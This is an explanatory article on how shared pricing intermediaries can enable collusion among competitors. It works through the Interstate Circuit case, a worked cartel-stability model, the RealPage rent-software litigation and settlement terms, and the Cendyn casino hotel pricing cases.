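# Shared algorithmic intermediaries as hubs for collusion among competitors

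## How a shared intermediary can link competitors

Firms collude when they hold back from competing so they can earn more together, usually at their customers' expense. In the familiar version, executives meet privately and agree on a price. Competitors can also coordinate without meeting if each deals separately with the same supplier, consultant, data service or computer program. A shared intermediary is a person, firm or program that serves several competitors at once and influences or monitors what they do. One current example is RealPage, whose software recommends rents to American landlords, many of whom compete for the same tenants.

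Sharing an intermediary is common and often sensible. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, looks at companies that train a pricing program on their clients' data and sell the clients its recommendations. Such a company has more data than any one client, can afford specialists, and can spread the cost of a better program over many buyers. But competition depends on firms setting their prices independently, and firms that share an adviser may not be doing so.

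### Hub, spokes and rim

Lawyers picture the arrangement as a wheel. The hub is the shared intermediary, the spokes are the competitors it deals with, and the rim is the agreement among those competitors. The standard example is *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939), a U.S. Supreme Court case about cinema tickets.

Interstate Circuit and an affiliated company ran 109 cinemas, mostly in Texas, and each paid more than 74 percent of the licence fees that the big film distributors collected from cinemas in its territory. Their first-run cinemas, which showed new films first, mostly charged 40 cents or more for a good evening seat. Independent "subsequent-run" cinemas showed the same films later, and most charged 15 cents or less. On July 11, 1934, the two companies' general manager, R. J. O'Donnell, wrote to eight distributors. Together they handled about 75 percent of the first-class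 feature films shown in the United States. He told them that if they wanted Interstate to keep showing their films in its first-run cinemas, they had to forbid later cinemas to show those films for less than 25 cents in the evening or as half of a double bill. Each letter named all eight distributors as addressees.

O'Donnell and the companies' president then met each distributor separately. According to Applied Antitrust's *The Seminal Conspiracy Cases*, a set of teaching notes, all eight accepted the demands for four of the six Texas cities where Interstate operated, and wrote them into their licences in identical language. The government had no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the demands with each other, but the Court upheld the finding of a single conspiracy by five votes to three. Each distributor knew that the other seven had received the same letter. A distributor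 that imposed the new terms alone risked losing the business and goodwill of the cheaper cinemas, but all eight could expect higher profits if they acted together. The Court added that competitors conspire if they accept an invitation to join a plan that restrains trade, knowing that the plan calls for joint action.

Justice Owen Roberts, in dissent, thought the evidence was too weak to support that inference. In his view, a distributor that knew its rivals might accept Interstate's demands had only learned which terms it had to match to keep Interstate's business. The same disagreement arises whenever several firms buy the same software and each knows the others have too.

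The rim mattered because of what the distributors could lawfully do alone. At the time a copyright owner could set admission prices in its own licences, but competing owners could not agree with one another on what those prices would be. (The Court found the separate contracts with Interstate unlawful too, since they protected a rival cinema owner from competition.)

### Explicit and tacit collusion

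Collusion is explicit when competitors agree, by words or acts, to restrain competition, and tacit when they sustain that restraint by reacting to one another without any agreement. For example, two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can collude tacitly by watching each other's price signs. If each owner has learned that the other responds to every price cut within the hour, neither has much reason to cut. Both may then charge a supracompetitive price, which is higher than the price that would result if each firm set its own independently.

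Drivers pay the same at the pump whether or not the firms agreed on the price, but the law depends on how the firms arrived at it. *Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021) collects American judges' reasons for this distinction. Richard Posner observed that the relevant statute does not require sellers to compete and only forbids them to agree not to. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, argued in 1988 that although parallel pricing without an agreement is undesirable, no court can sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals' likely responses when it sets its prices. In the cinema case, the judges had specific terms to prohibit, and the decree, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Interstate Circuit, Inc*, barred the distributors from putting the price and double-bill restrictions into future licences. When competitors share an intermediary, a court can often intervene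 in a similar way by ordering changes to a contract, a data feed or a program.

### What the law requires

In the United States, section 1 of the *Sherman Act* of 1890 outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A corporation that breaks it can be fined up to $100 million, and an individual can be fined up to $1 million, imprisoned for up to ten years, or both. Courts read all three terms as meaning an agreement, which need not be formal. In a 1946 case against the big tobacco companies, the Supreme Court held that "a unity of purpose or a common design and understanding" was enough.

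Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, a court applies one of two tests. The per se rule condemns certain agreements without examining their effects or reasons. Price fixing is the leading example. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co., Inc.* (1940), the oil companies could not defend themselves by pointing to the market abuses they had hoped to cure. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason. A speech from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition agencies, describes this test as weighing the threatened harm to competition against the likely benefits. A plaintiff who can prove a rim agreement on price therefore has a much easier case than one who can prove only that each firm signed its own contract with the hub. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), in mid-2026 the two agencies were rewriting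 their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, at a time when pricing algorithms and new ways of sharing information had complicated the subject.

In the European Union, the corresponding rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices" (coordination that falls short of an agreement) if they have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include price fixing and limits on production, technical development and investment. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) explain that some conduct is harmful enough by nature that authorities need not study its effects. This can include competitors telling each other their future prices or production capacities. This approach closely resembles the per se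 rule, but European firms may still argue that their arrangement brings efficiencies, is indispensable to achieving them, gives consumers a share of the benefits, and preserves competition. The Commission thinks a cartel is very unlikely to meet these conditions.

### Why collusion needs detection and punishment

A small example shows why collusion is hard to sustain and what a hub could contribute. Two firms sell similar products and have no costs. If a firm charges p and its rival charges r, the firm sells

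q = 10 − 2p + r

units per period. A firm that raises its price by 1 loses two sales, one of which goes to the rival.

Each firm's profit is p(10 − 2p + r). For any given r, that profit is highest where 10 − 4p + r = 0, which gives p = (10 + r)/4. When both firms price this way, they settle at p = 10/3, or about 3.33. Each sells 6.67 units and earns 22.2.

If one person now chooses both prices and sets them at a common price p, each firm sells 10 − p and earns p(10 − p). This profit peaks at 25 when p = 5, and both firms earn more than before. But if one firm keeps charging 5, the other can earn even more by cutting its price to (10 + 5)/4 = 3.75. It then sells 7.5 units and earns 28.1, while its rival's profit falls to 18.8.

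| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 3.33 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Both charge 5 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| First charges 3.75, second charges 5 | 28.1 | 18.8 |

If the firms meet only once, a promise to charge 5 is worthless, since each gains by breaking it. Repetition changes the sum. Let the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit of profit due next period. A patient firm has a δ near 1. Suppose each firm charges 5 for as long as the other does, and goes back to 3.33 for good after any undercutting. Economists call this kind of strategy a grim trigger. Keeping to the arrangement is worth 25/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 28.1 once and 22.2 in every later period. So a firm keeps to it if

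25/(1 − δ) ≥ 28.1 + 22.2δ/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (28.125 − 25)/(28.125 − 22.222) ≈ 0.53.

Firms that value next period's profit at less than 53 percent of today's will cheat, and the arrangement collapses.

The result depends on how quickly a firm learns that its rival has undercut it. If it takes two periods to find out, the cheat collects 28.1 twice, the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.53, and the threshold rises to about 0.73. If it never finds out, cheating is always profitable, however patient the firms are. The size of the penalty also matters. Going back to 3.33 is a mild response, because a firm would do that anyway when competing. Dorner distinguishes this from costly punishment, in which a firm sacrifices its own profit to hurt the one that cheated. A rival that charged nothing forever would hold the cheat to 12.5 per period at best and lower the threshold to 0.20, but it would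 also earn nothing itself, so the cheat may doubt that it would carry on.

When coordination succeeds and both prices rise from 3.33 to 5, the firms together gain about 5.6 per period. Buyers lose about 19.4, counting both the higher price on what they still buy and the purchases they give up.

### How a data analytics firm changes the three tasks

A cartel must coordinate on an outcome, monitor whether its members comply, and punish those who do not. Suppliers have long helped with all three tasks. For example, a manufacturer can print a suggested retail price, notice on a visit to a shop that the owner is charging less, and delay the next delivery. Harrington argues that a data analytics firm does each task better.

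A suggested retail price is a crude way to coordinate competitors because it does not change with demand and is the same for every kind of customer. A pricing program can give each client new prices as conditions change and different prices for each narrow group of buyers, which makes collusion more profitable.

Monitoring improves more, because clients routinely send the firm their actual prices, which it can compare with the prices it recommended. A client that sent false figures would get worse recommendations. Harrington expects monitoring by such a hub to be close to perfect, which in the two-firm example would lower the threshold from 0.73 to 0.53.

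The firm can threaten to punish a client that cheats by withdrawing its service. If losing the program cost a client a further 2 per period in the example, a cheat would end up with 20.2 instead of 22.2, and the threshold would fall from 0.53 to about 0.40. The more useful the program is for legitimate purposes, the more a client stands to lose. Harrington has also worked out this link in formal models.

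A hub might not carry out such a threat. The retailer Toys "R" Us pressed toy makers to limit what they sold to cheap warehouse clubs, and the courts accepted that the makers feared losing its business. But Saravia and Gilbert (2026) argue in *Analyzing Economic Incentives in “Hub-and-Spoke” Conspiracies* that the retailer would have hurt itself badly by dropping the most popular toys. The same doubt applies to a software company, which gives up a large fee if it expels a large client. Harrington's argument shows what a data analytics firm is well placed to do, but not whether any particular firm does it.

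### Three routes to harm

Harrington separates three ways in which a common pricing adviser can damage competition.

The intermediary and its clients may have a price-fixing agreement. As in the cinema case, but with software in place of the letter, the competitors agree to use the same program, to follow its recommendations, or both. The rim is hard to prove. Good evidence would be messages in which the hub told each client that the program would produce supracompetitive prices, urged the client to adopt them, and made clear that it was telling the others the same. But clients pay a pricing adviser to talk about prices, whereas a cinema chain has no obvious reason to dictate what other cinemas charge, so an adviser's innocent and guilty conversations can look alike. Harrington also rejects the argument, often made by plaintiffs, that no firm would hand over confidential data unless it knew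 that its competitors were doing so too. In Harrington's view, a firm might well do so alone, because better pricing is worth having whatever its competitors do.

The firms may instead have agreed only to exchange information, which may itself soften competition. A seller that knows its rivals' plans has less reason to fear that they will undercut it. According to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis's summary of the European Commission's guidelines, competitors that agree to use a common pricing algorithm are fixing prices, while those that only subscribe to the same outside tool may be taking part in an unlawful exchange if the tool draws on their sensitive data. Under the guidelines, the intermediary can also be liable if it passes on such data intending to help the participants achieve their common aim, and either knows of their anticompetitive conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it and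 accepted the risk.

The intermediary may also cause the harm without its clients requesting, approving or knowing about it. It might build a mark-up into every recommendation because clients who earn more will pay more for the program. Customers then pay a collusive price even though no client has colluded. Because section 1 requires an agreement, this route is the hardest to reach under American law.

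### Five questions to ask of any intermediary

The same facts decide how dangerous a shared intermediary is, whether it recommends rents or audits laboratories.

1. What nonpublic data goes in? Nonpublic data is information about a firm's prices, costs, capacity or plans that rivals could not otherwise see. An adviser that works from published prices tells its clients little that they could not have found out for themselves.

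2. What comes back? The European Commission suggests that competitors who need to pool data appoint an independent trustee, who collects each firm's figures and returns only aggregates. The trustee sits at the hub just as a cartel's organiser would, and sees just as much. The protection lies in how little it gives back. American officials now press companies on the same two points: Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that a senior Justice Department official urged them to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go.

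3. Whose objective does the intermediary serve? Interstate was protecting its own cinemas. Other hubs work for the spokes, and Saravia and Gilbert argue that these must get something for it, either a share of the extra profit or relief from a threat. A program built to maximise its clients' joint profit behaves differently from one that treats each client as a separate business.

4. How does it detect and punish departures? Interstate could check a ticket price at any box office, and could stop showing a distributor's films. An intermediary that never learns whether clients took its advice, and treats them the same either way, adds little to the stability of a cartel.

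5. Who outside the arrangement pays? In Texas it was the independent cinemas and their audiences. Cinemas in poor districts relied on cheap double bills to fill their seats, and many of them closed.

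## RealPage: rent recommendations from pooled landlord data

The Justice Department describes RealPage, a company in Richardson, Texas, as the largest commercial supplier of rent-setting software for ordinary American rental buildings. RealPage could collect its clients' records every night and send each client a price every day, while O'Donnell had needed letters and meetings to reach the film distributors. Renters, states and the federal government sued over the arrangement, and the largest of those cases have ended in settlements, none of which contains a finding that RealPage or any landlord broke the law.

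### From lease records to a daily rent

Two of RealPage's three pricing programs, AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and YieldStar, drew on records pooled from competing landlords. The third, Lease Rent Options (LRO), works from figures that each landlord enters. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how the programs worked and explains the government's case and the settlement. Because RealPage settled before trial, this account was not tested in one.

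AIRM and YieldStar drew data from the property management software landlords use to track leases and payments, such as RealPage's own OneSite. This data included rental applications, newly signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and occupancy projections. It also included the rent tenants paid after discounts, lease end dates, and the number of people who had come to view the building, according to the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), a critique by a nonprofit that promotes competition. Competing landlords can look up each other's advertised rents online, but they ordinarily cannot learn what discounts tenants received or how many leases end next month. RealPage gathered more of this information by phoning and emailing landlords for what it called market surveys.

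AIRM then used three models trained on pooled records. The first, AI Demand, predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment in a given building. The other two, AI Supply I and AI Supply II, predicted whether a tenant whose lease was ending would renew it, one before the landlord approved a new rent and the other after. These forecasts helped the program estimate supply and demand for each floor plan, a group of similar apartments in the same building.

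To turn the forecast into a price, the program used the number of apartments the landlord wanted to let by the end of the leasing period and an estimate of how demand responds to rent. It also used a market minimum and maximum taken from other buildings' rents. It generally recommended a higher rent if the building was likely to fill too quickly and a lower one if it was likely to fill too slowly. The landlord received a recommended rent for each floor plan and a price for each apartment.

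RealPage collected a great deal of nonpublic data, but no landlord had to see a rival's lease. Like the trustee in the European guidelines, RealPage returned only a summary, which in its case was a recommended price. When the Justice Department announced its suit, it quoted a RealPage executive telling a landlord that competitors' data could show where the landlord "may have a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase for ..."

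### Floors, defaults and advisers

Rules that RealPage called guardrails overrode the models. Under the most important one, the government alleged, the software did not recommend rents below the bottom of the market range but did recommend rents above the top. If the range for a one-bedroom floor plan ran from $1,800 to $2,200 and the program calculated a rent of $1,700, it would still recommend $1,800. If it calculated $2,300, it could recommend $2,300. This "hard floor" applied to every landlord who used the program, which discouraged undercutting.

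Another rule raised the recommended rent once a floor plan had reached its target occupancy. A third limited how much the recommendation could change from one day to the next. The program could also reduce the target number of leases, and a landlord with fewer apartments to fill can hold out for a higher rent.

Other features affected whether landlords followed the recommended rents. A landlord could switch on "auto-accept", which put the recommendations into effect without review. According to the government, rejecting a recommendation took time and trouble. RealPage also employed pricing advisers, who discussed rents and software settings with clients and monitored whether they complied. Although this monitoring gave RealPage a way to detect departures, the government emphasized persuasion and inconvenience more than punishment.

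Competing landlords also spoke to each other directly at RealPage user meetings, where they discussed pricing strategies and market trends, drawing on nonpublic data. The government also alleged that everyone understood the purpose. RealPage and its clients used the saying that a rising tide raises all ships to explain that recommended rents would move with the top and bottom of the market. One landlord called the algorithm's use of other subscribers' proprietary data to suggest rents "classic price fixing".

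RealPage answers that landlords set their own rents, that they could refuse any recommendation, and that the software recommended cuts as well as increases. It also maintains that the software led to lower rents and fewer empty apartments. After the settlement, RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, complained of "a great deal of misinformation" and defended the company's past use of aggregated and anonymized landlord data, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

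The point about cuts is the weaker of the two, because a program can recommend lower rents in a bad month and still recommend smaller cuts than competing landlords would have made. The relevant comparison is between actual rents and those that independent pricing would have produced, which economists have tried to measure. The freedom to refuse, which also mattered in court, is the stronger point because a landlord who ignores the program competes much as before.

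### Renters and the government go to court

In October 2022 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation into RealPage's software and rising rents. Renters began suing within days. Over that winter they filed a series of class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, as Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, recounts. A federal court in Nashville, Tennessee, took charge of the combined case. (Yardi, which sells competing rent software, faced similar suits.)

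The renters wanted the court to apply the per se rule, which would have spared them from proving that the arrangement harmed competition. In December 2023 Chief Judge Waverly Crenshaw let the main case go ahead, but under the rule of reason. Crenshaw found evidence of a rim because each landlord gave RealPage confidential data knowing that RealPage would require the same from other competing landlords and use all of it to advise them. But the landlords had kept some freedom to depart from the recommendations, and the judge was unwilling to condemn such a new arrangement without looking at its effects.

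Harrington's objection to inferring a rim from shared data applies here, but the landlords never got to argue it to a jury. The renters also never had to prove at trial that the software had raised rents in particular cities, which would have been slow and expensive under the rule of reason.

The federal government and a group of states sued RealPage in the Middle District of North Carolina on August 23, 2024. On January 7, 2025, the federal government added six property management companies as defendants: Camden, Cortland, Cushman & Wakefield with its affiliate Pinnacle, Greystar, LivCor and Willow Bridge. Greystar, the biggest, manages more than 820,000 rental units, according to Courthouse News.

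The government made three claims. First, it alleged that RealPage and the landlords had agreed to share and use competitively sensitive information. Second, it alleged that the landlords had agreed to use software that aligned their pricing. For this claim, the government relied on the spokes, the separate contracts between RealPage and each landlord, and argued that together they harmed competition. This made it less important to prove that the landlords had made any promises to one another. Third, it alleged that RealPage had monopolized, or tried to monopolize, the market for rent-setting software. The government argued that RealPage held so much landlord data that a rival could not compete without making similar data agreements.

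### What the federal settlement removes

RealPage and the Justice Department filed their settlement on November 24, 2025, and a federal judge had approved it by May 19, 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). The company may continue to sell rent recommendations but must change how it produces them.

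The terms distinguish between two stages defined in the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025). "Model training" is the analysis of past data to build or adjust a model. "Runtime operation" is everything the program does when a landlord runs it to price a particular building.

At runtime, RealPage may not price a landlord's building using other landlords' nonpublic data. This removes the central part of the alleged mechanism, in which one landlord's lease records helped set another's rent the next day. The program also can no longer use competitors' confidential rents to work out the floor and ceiling of the market range.

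One exception is for new buildings, which may lack the two years of records that the program needs. RealPage used to fill the gap with records from elsewhere. It must now look first to the same owner's other buildings. If none is comparable, it may use another owner's records, but only from a different metropolitan area, and it may not use the same records for two competing buildings in one area. RealPage may also make limited use of market surveys from before September 30, 2024, though it may not conduct new ones for its pricing products.

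RealPage may train its models on other landlords' nonpublic data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from an active lease. Twelve months is the most common length for an American lease, and only about 7 percent run longer, so the settlement treats a copy of the database that is at least 16 months old as free of active leases. For example, a model that RealPage put into service in December 2026 could learn from a copy made in August 2025. This keeps the models from learning current rents and landlords' plans, but they can still learn older patterns in tenant behavior. RealPage may also use other landlords' rental prices to train only AI Supply II, which needs the renewal rent to predict whether a tenant will accept it.

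The rule's age limit applies only to data used for training. At runtime, RealPage may not use other landlords' data of any age, apart from the exceptions, so it cannot price one landlord's apartment directly from a competitor's year-old lease.

RealPage's three existing models may not distinguish between places at a finer level than the state, and any new model trained on competitors' nonpublic data may not distinguish between places within the country at all. These limits stop a model from using pooled data to learn what is peculiar to a local market such as Dallas or Charlotte, where landlords compete for tenants. The department allowed the state-level exception because states tend to be larger than the largest local market in its complaint.

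RealPage may not pass one owner's nonpublic data to another through its pricing products, even if the data are aggregated, anonymized or old. This is stricter than the European advice about trustees. The terms also restrict what landlords can learn from people instead of the software. Pricing advisers may not reveal nonpublic data when they help a client set rents. At user meetings, RealPage may explain how its products work but may not discuss pricing strategies or market trends drawn from nonpublic data. A person with antitrust training must attend, and if anyone raises a forbidden subject, RealPage must report it within 30 days.

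**Features.** RealPage also had to redesign the parts of the program that pushed rents upwards or made them hard to refuse.

| Feature | New requirement | What this removes |
|---|---|---|
| Market floor and ceiling | A landlord can let recommendations fall as far below the floor as they may rise above the ceiling | The hard floor |
| Limit on daily changes | The same percentage applies to increases and cuts, and the landlord chooses it | A tilt towards increases |
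| Rule for full buildings | RealPage uses only the building's own information | Competitors' data as a reason to charge more |
| Target number of leases | RealPage may not reduce it, except by rounding | Higher rents through artificial scarcity |
| Auto-accept | Each landlord sets its own limits, including the largest rise and cut | A common default |
| Refusals | RealPage may not obstruct them or reward acceptance | Pressure to follow the program |

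In the earlier example, a landlord who let recommendations rise 5 percent above the $2,200 ceiling, to $2,310, would also need the option to let them fall 5 percent below the $1,800 floor, to $1,710. Using that option would allow a recommendation of $1,750, but still not $1,700.

A monitor selected by the department and paid by RealPage checks compliance for three years, a term the department can extend by up to 18 months. The monitor can interview staff, inspect the program's code, obtain documents showing how RealPage trains the models, and report to the department every year. Monitoring removes no part of the pricing mechanism, but it lets the department check whether a model still uses forbidden data, which nobody outside the company could otherwise do. Renters will not be able to check this from the reports, because the settlement keeps them within the executive branch except for legal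 proceedings and other disclosures the law requires.

**Duration.** The judgment lasts seven years, although the government may end it after four. If it runs the full seven years, the monitor will leave well before the end, and oversight will then depend on RealPage's annual certifications and the government's own inspections. During the first five years, the department can reopen the case if it decides the terms have not fully cured the harm it alleged.

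### The argument over what remains

The American Antitrust Institute accepts the settlement's aims but doubts that its terms achieve them. In its view, an "algorithmic cartel manager" collects competitors' data and gives them common pricing rules, and either practice alone can restrain competition. The institute argues that the settlement leaves RealPage substantial room to do both.

The first complaint about data is that RealPage still collects its clients' records every night, since the judgment limits only what the company may do with them. The institute also found a gap in the definitions, which exempt data that a client enters itself from the runtime ban on other landlords' nonpublic data. In a city with a few large landlords, one of them could gather its competitors' plans, type them in, and get a recommendation that took them into account. The exception suits LRO, which has always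 depended on what landlords type in.

The gap is real but narrower than the institute suggests. The institute says RealPage may also use such data for training, but the proposed judgment forbids that. The judgment also bars RealPage from giving one client access to data that another client entered. Each landlord would therefore have to collect the information itself, which would require the direct contact between competitors that a hub makes unnecessary. Such an exchange could itself be illegal, though the institute doubts that the government can police every local market for it.

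A second objection is that the phrase "Subject Property" is ambiguous. If it means only the building the program is pricing, every other owner's data are off limits. If it means any building that uses RealPage's pricing software, the ban protects only landlords who are not clients, and RealPage could continue pooling its clients' data almost unchanged. The institute thinks the first reading is probably right but fears that RealPage will adopt the second. It notes that the government went back to court in 2020 to clarify a 2010 settlement with Ticketmaster that the government had considered unambiguous.

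That reading would be hard for RealPage to defend. The department has stated in writing that recommendations may use only an owner's own nonpublic data and public information. RealPage has also agreed that a court may interpret the judgment in light of its purpose, which is to restore competition, and may hold the company in contempt even where a term is not clear on its face.

The objection about common pricing rules is harder to answer. The institute points out that RealPage could recommend a 20 percent increase to every client in a city without using any nonpublic data. Each landlord, knowing that its competitors had probably received similar advice, could safely raise rents by 10 percent. On a $2,000 apartment, the program would recommend $2,400 and the tenant would pay $2,200. Rents would rise even though every landlord had rejected the recommendation. Up-to-date public listings might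 also make up for much of what the models lose through the limits on the age and geography of their data.

The settlement partly addresses this. When a building lacks data, RealPage sometimes substitutes an artificial demand or supply curve that it has made without confidential information. The settlement bars it from using the same curve for competing owners in one metropolitan area. The ban on incentives and the landlord's control over limits also leave more room for independent decisions. But the settlement does not forbid RealPage from giving competing landlords the same general method or recommending rents above the competitive level. New laws in New York and California address shared pricing algorithms more directly.

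The Justice Department told the court that the settlement fully resolved its concerns (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). After receiving eight public comments, it stood by the terms (Justice Department, 2026, *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al*). Its main practical argument is that a trial would have taken time and money and might have ended in defeat, while the settlement changes the software now. It also expects that rivals who do not pool confidential data will find it easier to compete with RealPage.

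The judge's approval does not mean that the settlement's terms were the best available. Under the Tunney Act, which governs federal antitrust settlements, a court decides only whether the terms fall "within the reaches of the public interest." Judging by its text, the settlement deals thoroughly with pooled data but only partly with the effects of landlords sharing a program. How much it protects renters depends on which of the two was raising rents, and no trial established that.

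### Payments to renters and open cases

The renters' class action led to settlements totalling $359,925,000, which the law firms Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026) announced in July 2026. The Nashville court's approval appears in a filing of October 15. According to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the class consists of people who rented directly in a building licensed to use AIRM, YieldStar or LRO at any time between October 18, 2018 and November 21, 2025. It therefore includes tenants of landlords who used only LRO, the program without automatic pooling.

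The defendants who settled also agreed to change their business practices, and they deny all wrongdoing. The court found the settlements fair to the class without deciding whether the renters' allegations were true. The settlement amount is therefore a poor measure of the harm. Antitrust plaintiffs who win at trial can recover three times their losses, so a settlement reflects how much they might have won, their chances of winning, and the cost of a trial to both sides.

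The federal government has pursued settlements with the landlords one at a time. According to the filings listed in the Justice Department's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*, Cortland agreed to terms on the day it became a defendant, Greystar followed in August 2025, and LivCor followed in December 2025. In July 2026 the government filed a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, which it explained in the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), and it has since proposed one with Pinnacle.

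The states have their own claims. The federal judgment releases RealPage only from the United States' claims. RealPage's duty to help the government pursue the remaining landlords also depends on its settling with the states in the case. Greystar agreed to pay nine of the states $7 million. LivCor agreed to pay the same amount, and a judge entered that settlement in June 2026, as reported in MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026) records that LivCor consented without any finding or admission of liability. North Carolina's case against RealPage was still active when the court approved the federal settlement in May, according to Charlotte's WSOC-TV.

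The District of Columbia sued RealPage and 14 large landlords in November 2023, in its own courts under its own antitrust law. The federal settlement did not resolve that case. It also does not help or hinder any tenant who sues separately, who would still have to prove that RealPage and the landlords broke the law.

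## The casino hotel cases: shared software that courts found lawful

Guests sued casino hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City over the same pricing software. RealPage openly defended its use of competing landlords' data, but in the hotel cases the two sides disagreed about whether the software combined competitors' data at all. Federal trial judges dismissed both cases. An appeals court upheld the Las Vegas dismissal in 2025, but another revived the Atlantic City case on July 29, 2026. These rulings decided only whether the guests' allegations would amount to a violation if true, and nobody has yet had to prove in court how the software worked.

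### What the software took in and gave back

Cendyn, a hotel technology company, acquired the software in 2019 when it bought the developer, Rainmaker. The Ninth Circuit's appeal decision in the Las Vegas case, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), summarizes the guests' description of three products. GuestRev, the main one, continuously took in a hotel's own prices and occupancy and recommended room prices at least once a day. GroupRev quoted rates for group travel. RevCaster collected competitors' public prices for use in GuestRev's recommendations.

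Each hotel therefore supplied nonpublic data and received price recommendations, much as the landlords who used RealPage did. But the Las Vegas guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to recommend prices to another.

A hotel could put GuestRev on "autopilot", which sent the software's prices straight to the hotel's booking records. The hotel could also reject any recommendation, but the employee doing so needed permission within the software. The complaint did not specify which employees had that permission or how they obtained it. It quoted Cendyn's marketing claim that clients accepted 90 percent of GuestRev's recommendations. The record did not include the acceptance rate for the Las Vegas hotels.

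### Las Vegas

Richard Gibson and Roberto Manzo sued in 2023 on behalf of people who had rented rooms on the Las Vegas Strip. The hotel companies still in the case on appeal included Wynn, Treasure Island and Caesars, which ran eight hotels there. The guests first alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy in which the hotels had agreed among themselves to license the software and follow its prices. They also claimed that the separate licences had together raised prices, even without an agreement among the hotels. This second claim resembles the federal government's argument about RealPage's contracts with landlords.

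Judge Miranda Du dismissed both claims on May 8, 2024. One obstacle to finding a rim was that the hotels had started using the software years apart. Caesars began in late 2004, Wynn in 2008 and Treasure Island by about 2010, while Hard Rock and the Cosmopolitan were using it by 2014. Caesars could not have planned its 2004 adoption with the Cosmopolitan, which did not open until 2010. In the cinema case, by contrast, the film distributors had all received the same letter at once.

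The hotels had also kept the right to set their own prices and had not passed data to one another. Cendyn used its clients' data for research. But Du wrote, in a passage Harrington quotes, that "using data across all your customers for research" did not suggest that one customer could see another's confidential information, only that Cendyn was improving its products. The RealPage settlement similarly distinguishes training a model on past data from using competitors' data to set a particular price, although it restricts both.

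The guests gave up their hub-and-spoke claim on appeal, so the Ninth Circuit never decided whether the hotels had agreed with one another. It considered only the separate licences, and on August 15, 2025, it upheld the dismissal. Each licence required the hotel to pay Cendyn and Cendyn to supply the software. Neither duty limited how the hotel could price its rooms or reduced its incentive to compete. Section 1 requires an agreement to cause a restraint on competition, and the court held that a rise in prices after the hotels signed their licences did not establish causation. It therefore did not need to apply the rule of reason.

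The decision is fairly narrow. The court began by saying that the hotels would "undoubtedly violate Section 1" if they agreed among themselves to follow a third party's recommendations. It also relied on the fact that the plaintiffs did not claim Cendyn had shared confidential information among the hotels.

The guests then asked the Supreme Court whether agreements between a pricing vendor and competing firms were "categorically exempt" from the rule of reason. On April 20, 2026, the Court declined to hear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026). The denial ended the guests' appeal but set no national precedent, because the Court does not endorse a decision by declining to review it.

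### Atlantic City

The defendants in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.*, a Third Circuit case, include the companies behind Caesars, Harrah's, Tropicana, Borgata and Hard Rock in Atlantic City. Guests sued over the same software, but their complaint gave more detail about what happened to the hotels' data.

The federal trial court in New Jersey dismissed the case on September 30, 2024, finding that the alleged conspiracy "lacks a rim." According to Holland & Knight (2026), the trial judge read the complaint as not alleging that Cendyn had "pooled or otherwise commingled" the hotels' data. The Third Circuit, which hears appeals from New Jersey, pointed to an allegation that the software processed each hotel's nonpublic data "along with" similar data from its competitors. Much of the case depended on whether "along with" meant that one hotel's occupancy affected the price recommended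 to another, or only that Cendyn ran many hotels' data through the same program.

The Third Circuit read the complaint in the guests' favour, as a court must at this stage. The trial judge had wanted more detail about how the algorithm worked. According to Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (2026), the appeals court replied that the guests could hardly explain proprietary software before discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

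The guests still had to show that an agreement was plausible. Competitors often behave alike without agreeing to, so American courts look for "plus factors", circumstantial evidence that makes an agreement more likely. The Third Circuit found that the hotels had acted in parallel because they all used the software continuously over the same period, regardless of when each had started. It also credited the allegation that room rates rose by $15 to $60 while occupancy fell.

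That last pattern is more suspicious in a casino hotel than in an ordinary one, because guests also gamble. Suppose a casino hotel fills 900 rooms a night at $150 and earns another $100 from gambling per occupied room, for a total of $225,000. If it alone raises the rate to $180 and loses 100 bookings to competitors, its room revenue rises from $135,000 to $144,000, but its total falls to $224,000. If the other hotels raise their rates too and it loses only 40 bookings, its total rises to $240,800. In this example, the higher rate increases total revenue only if competitors do not undercut it.

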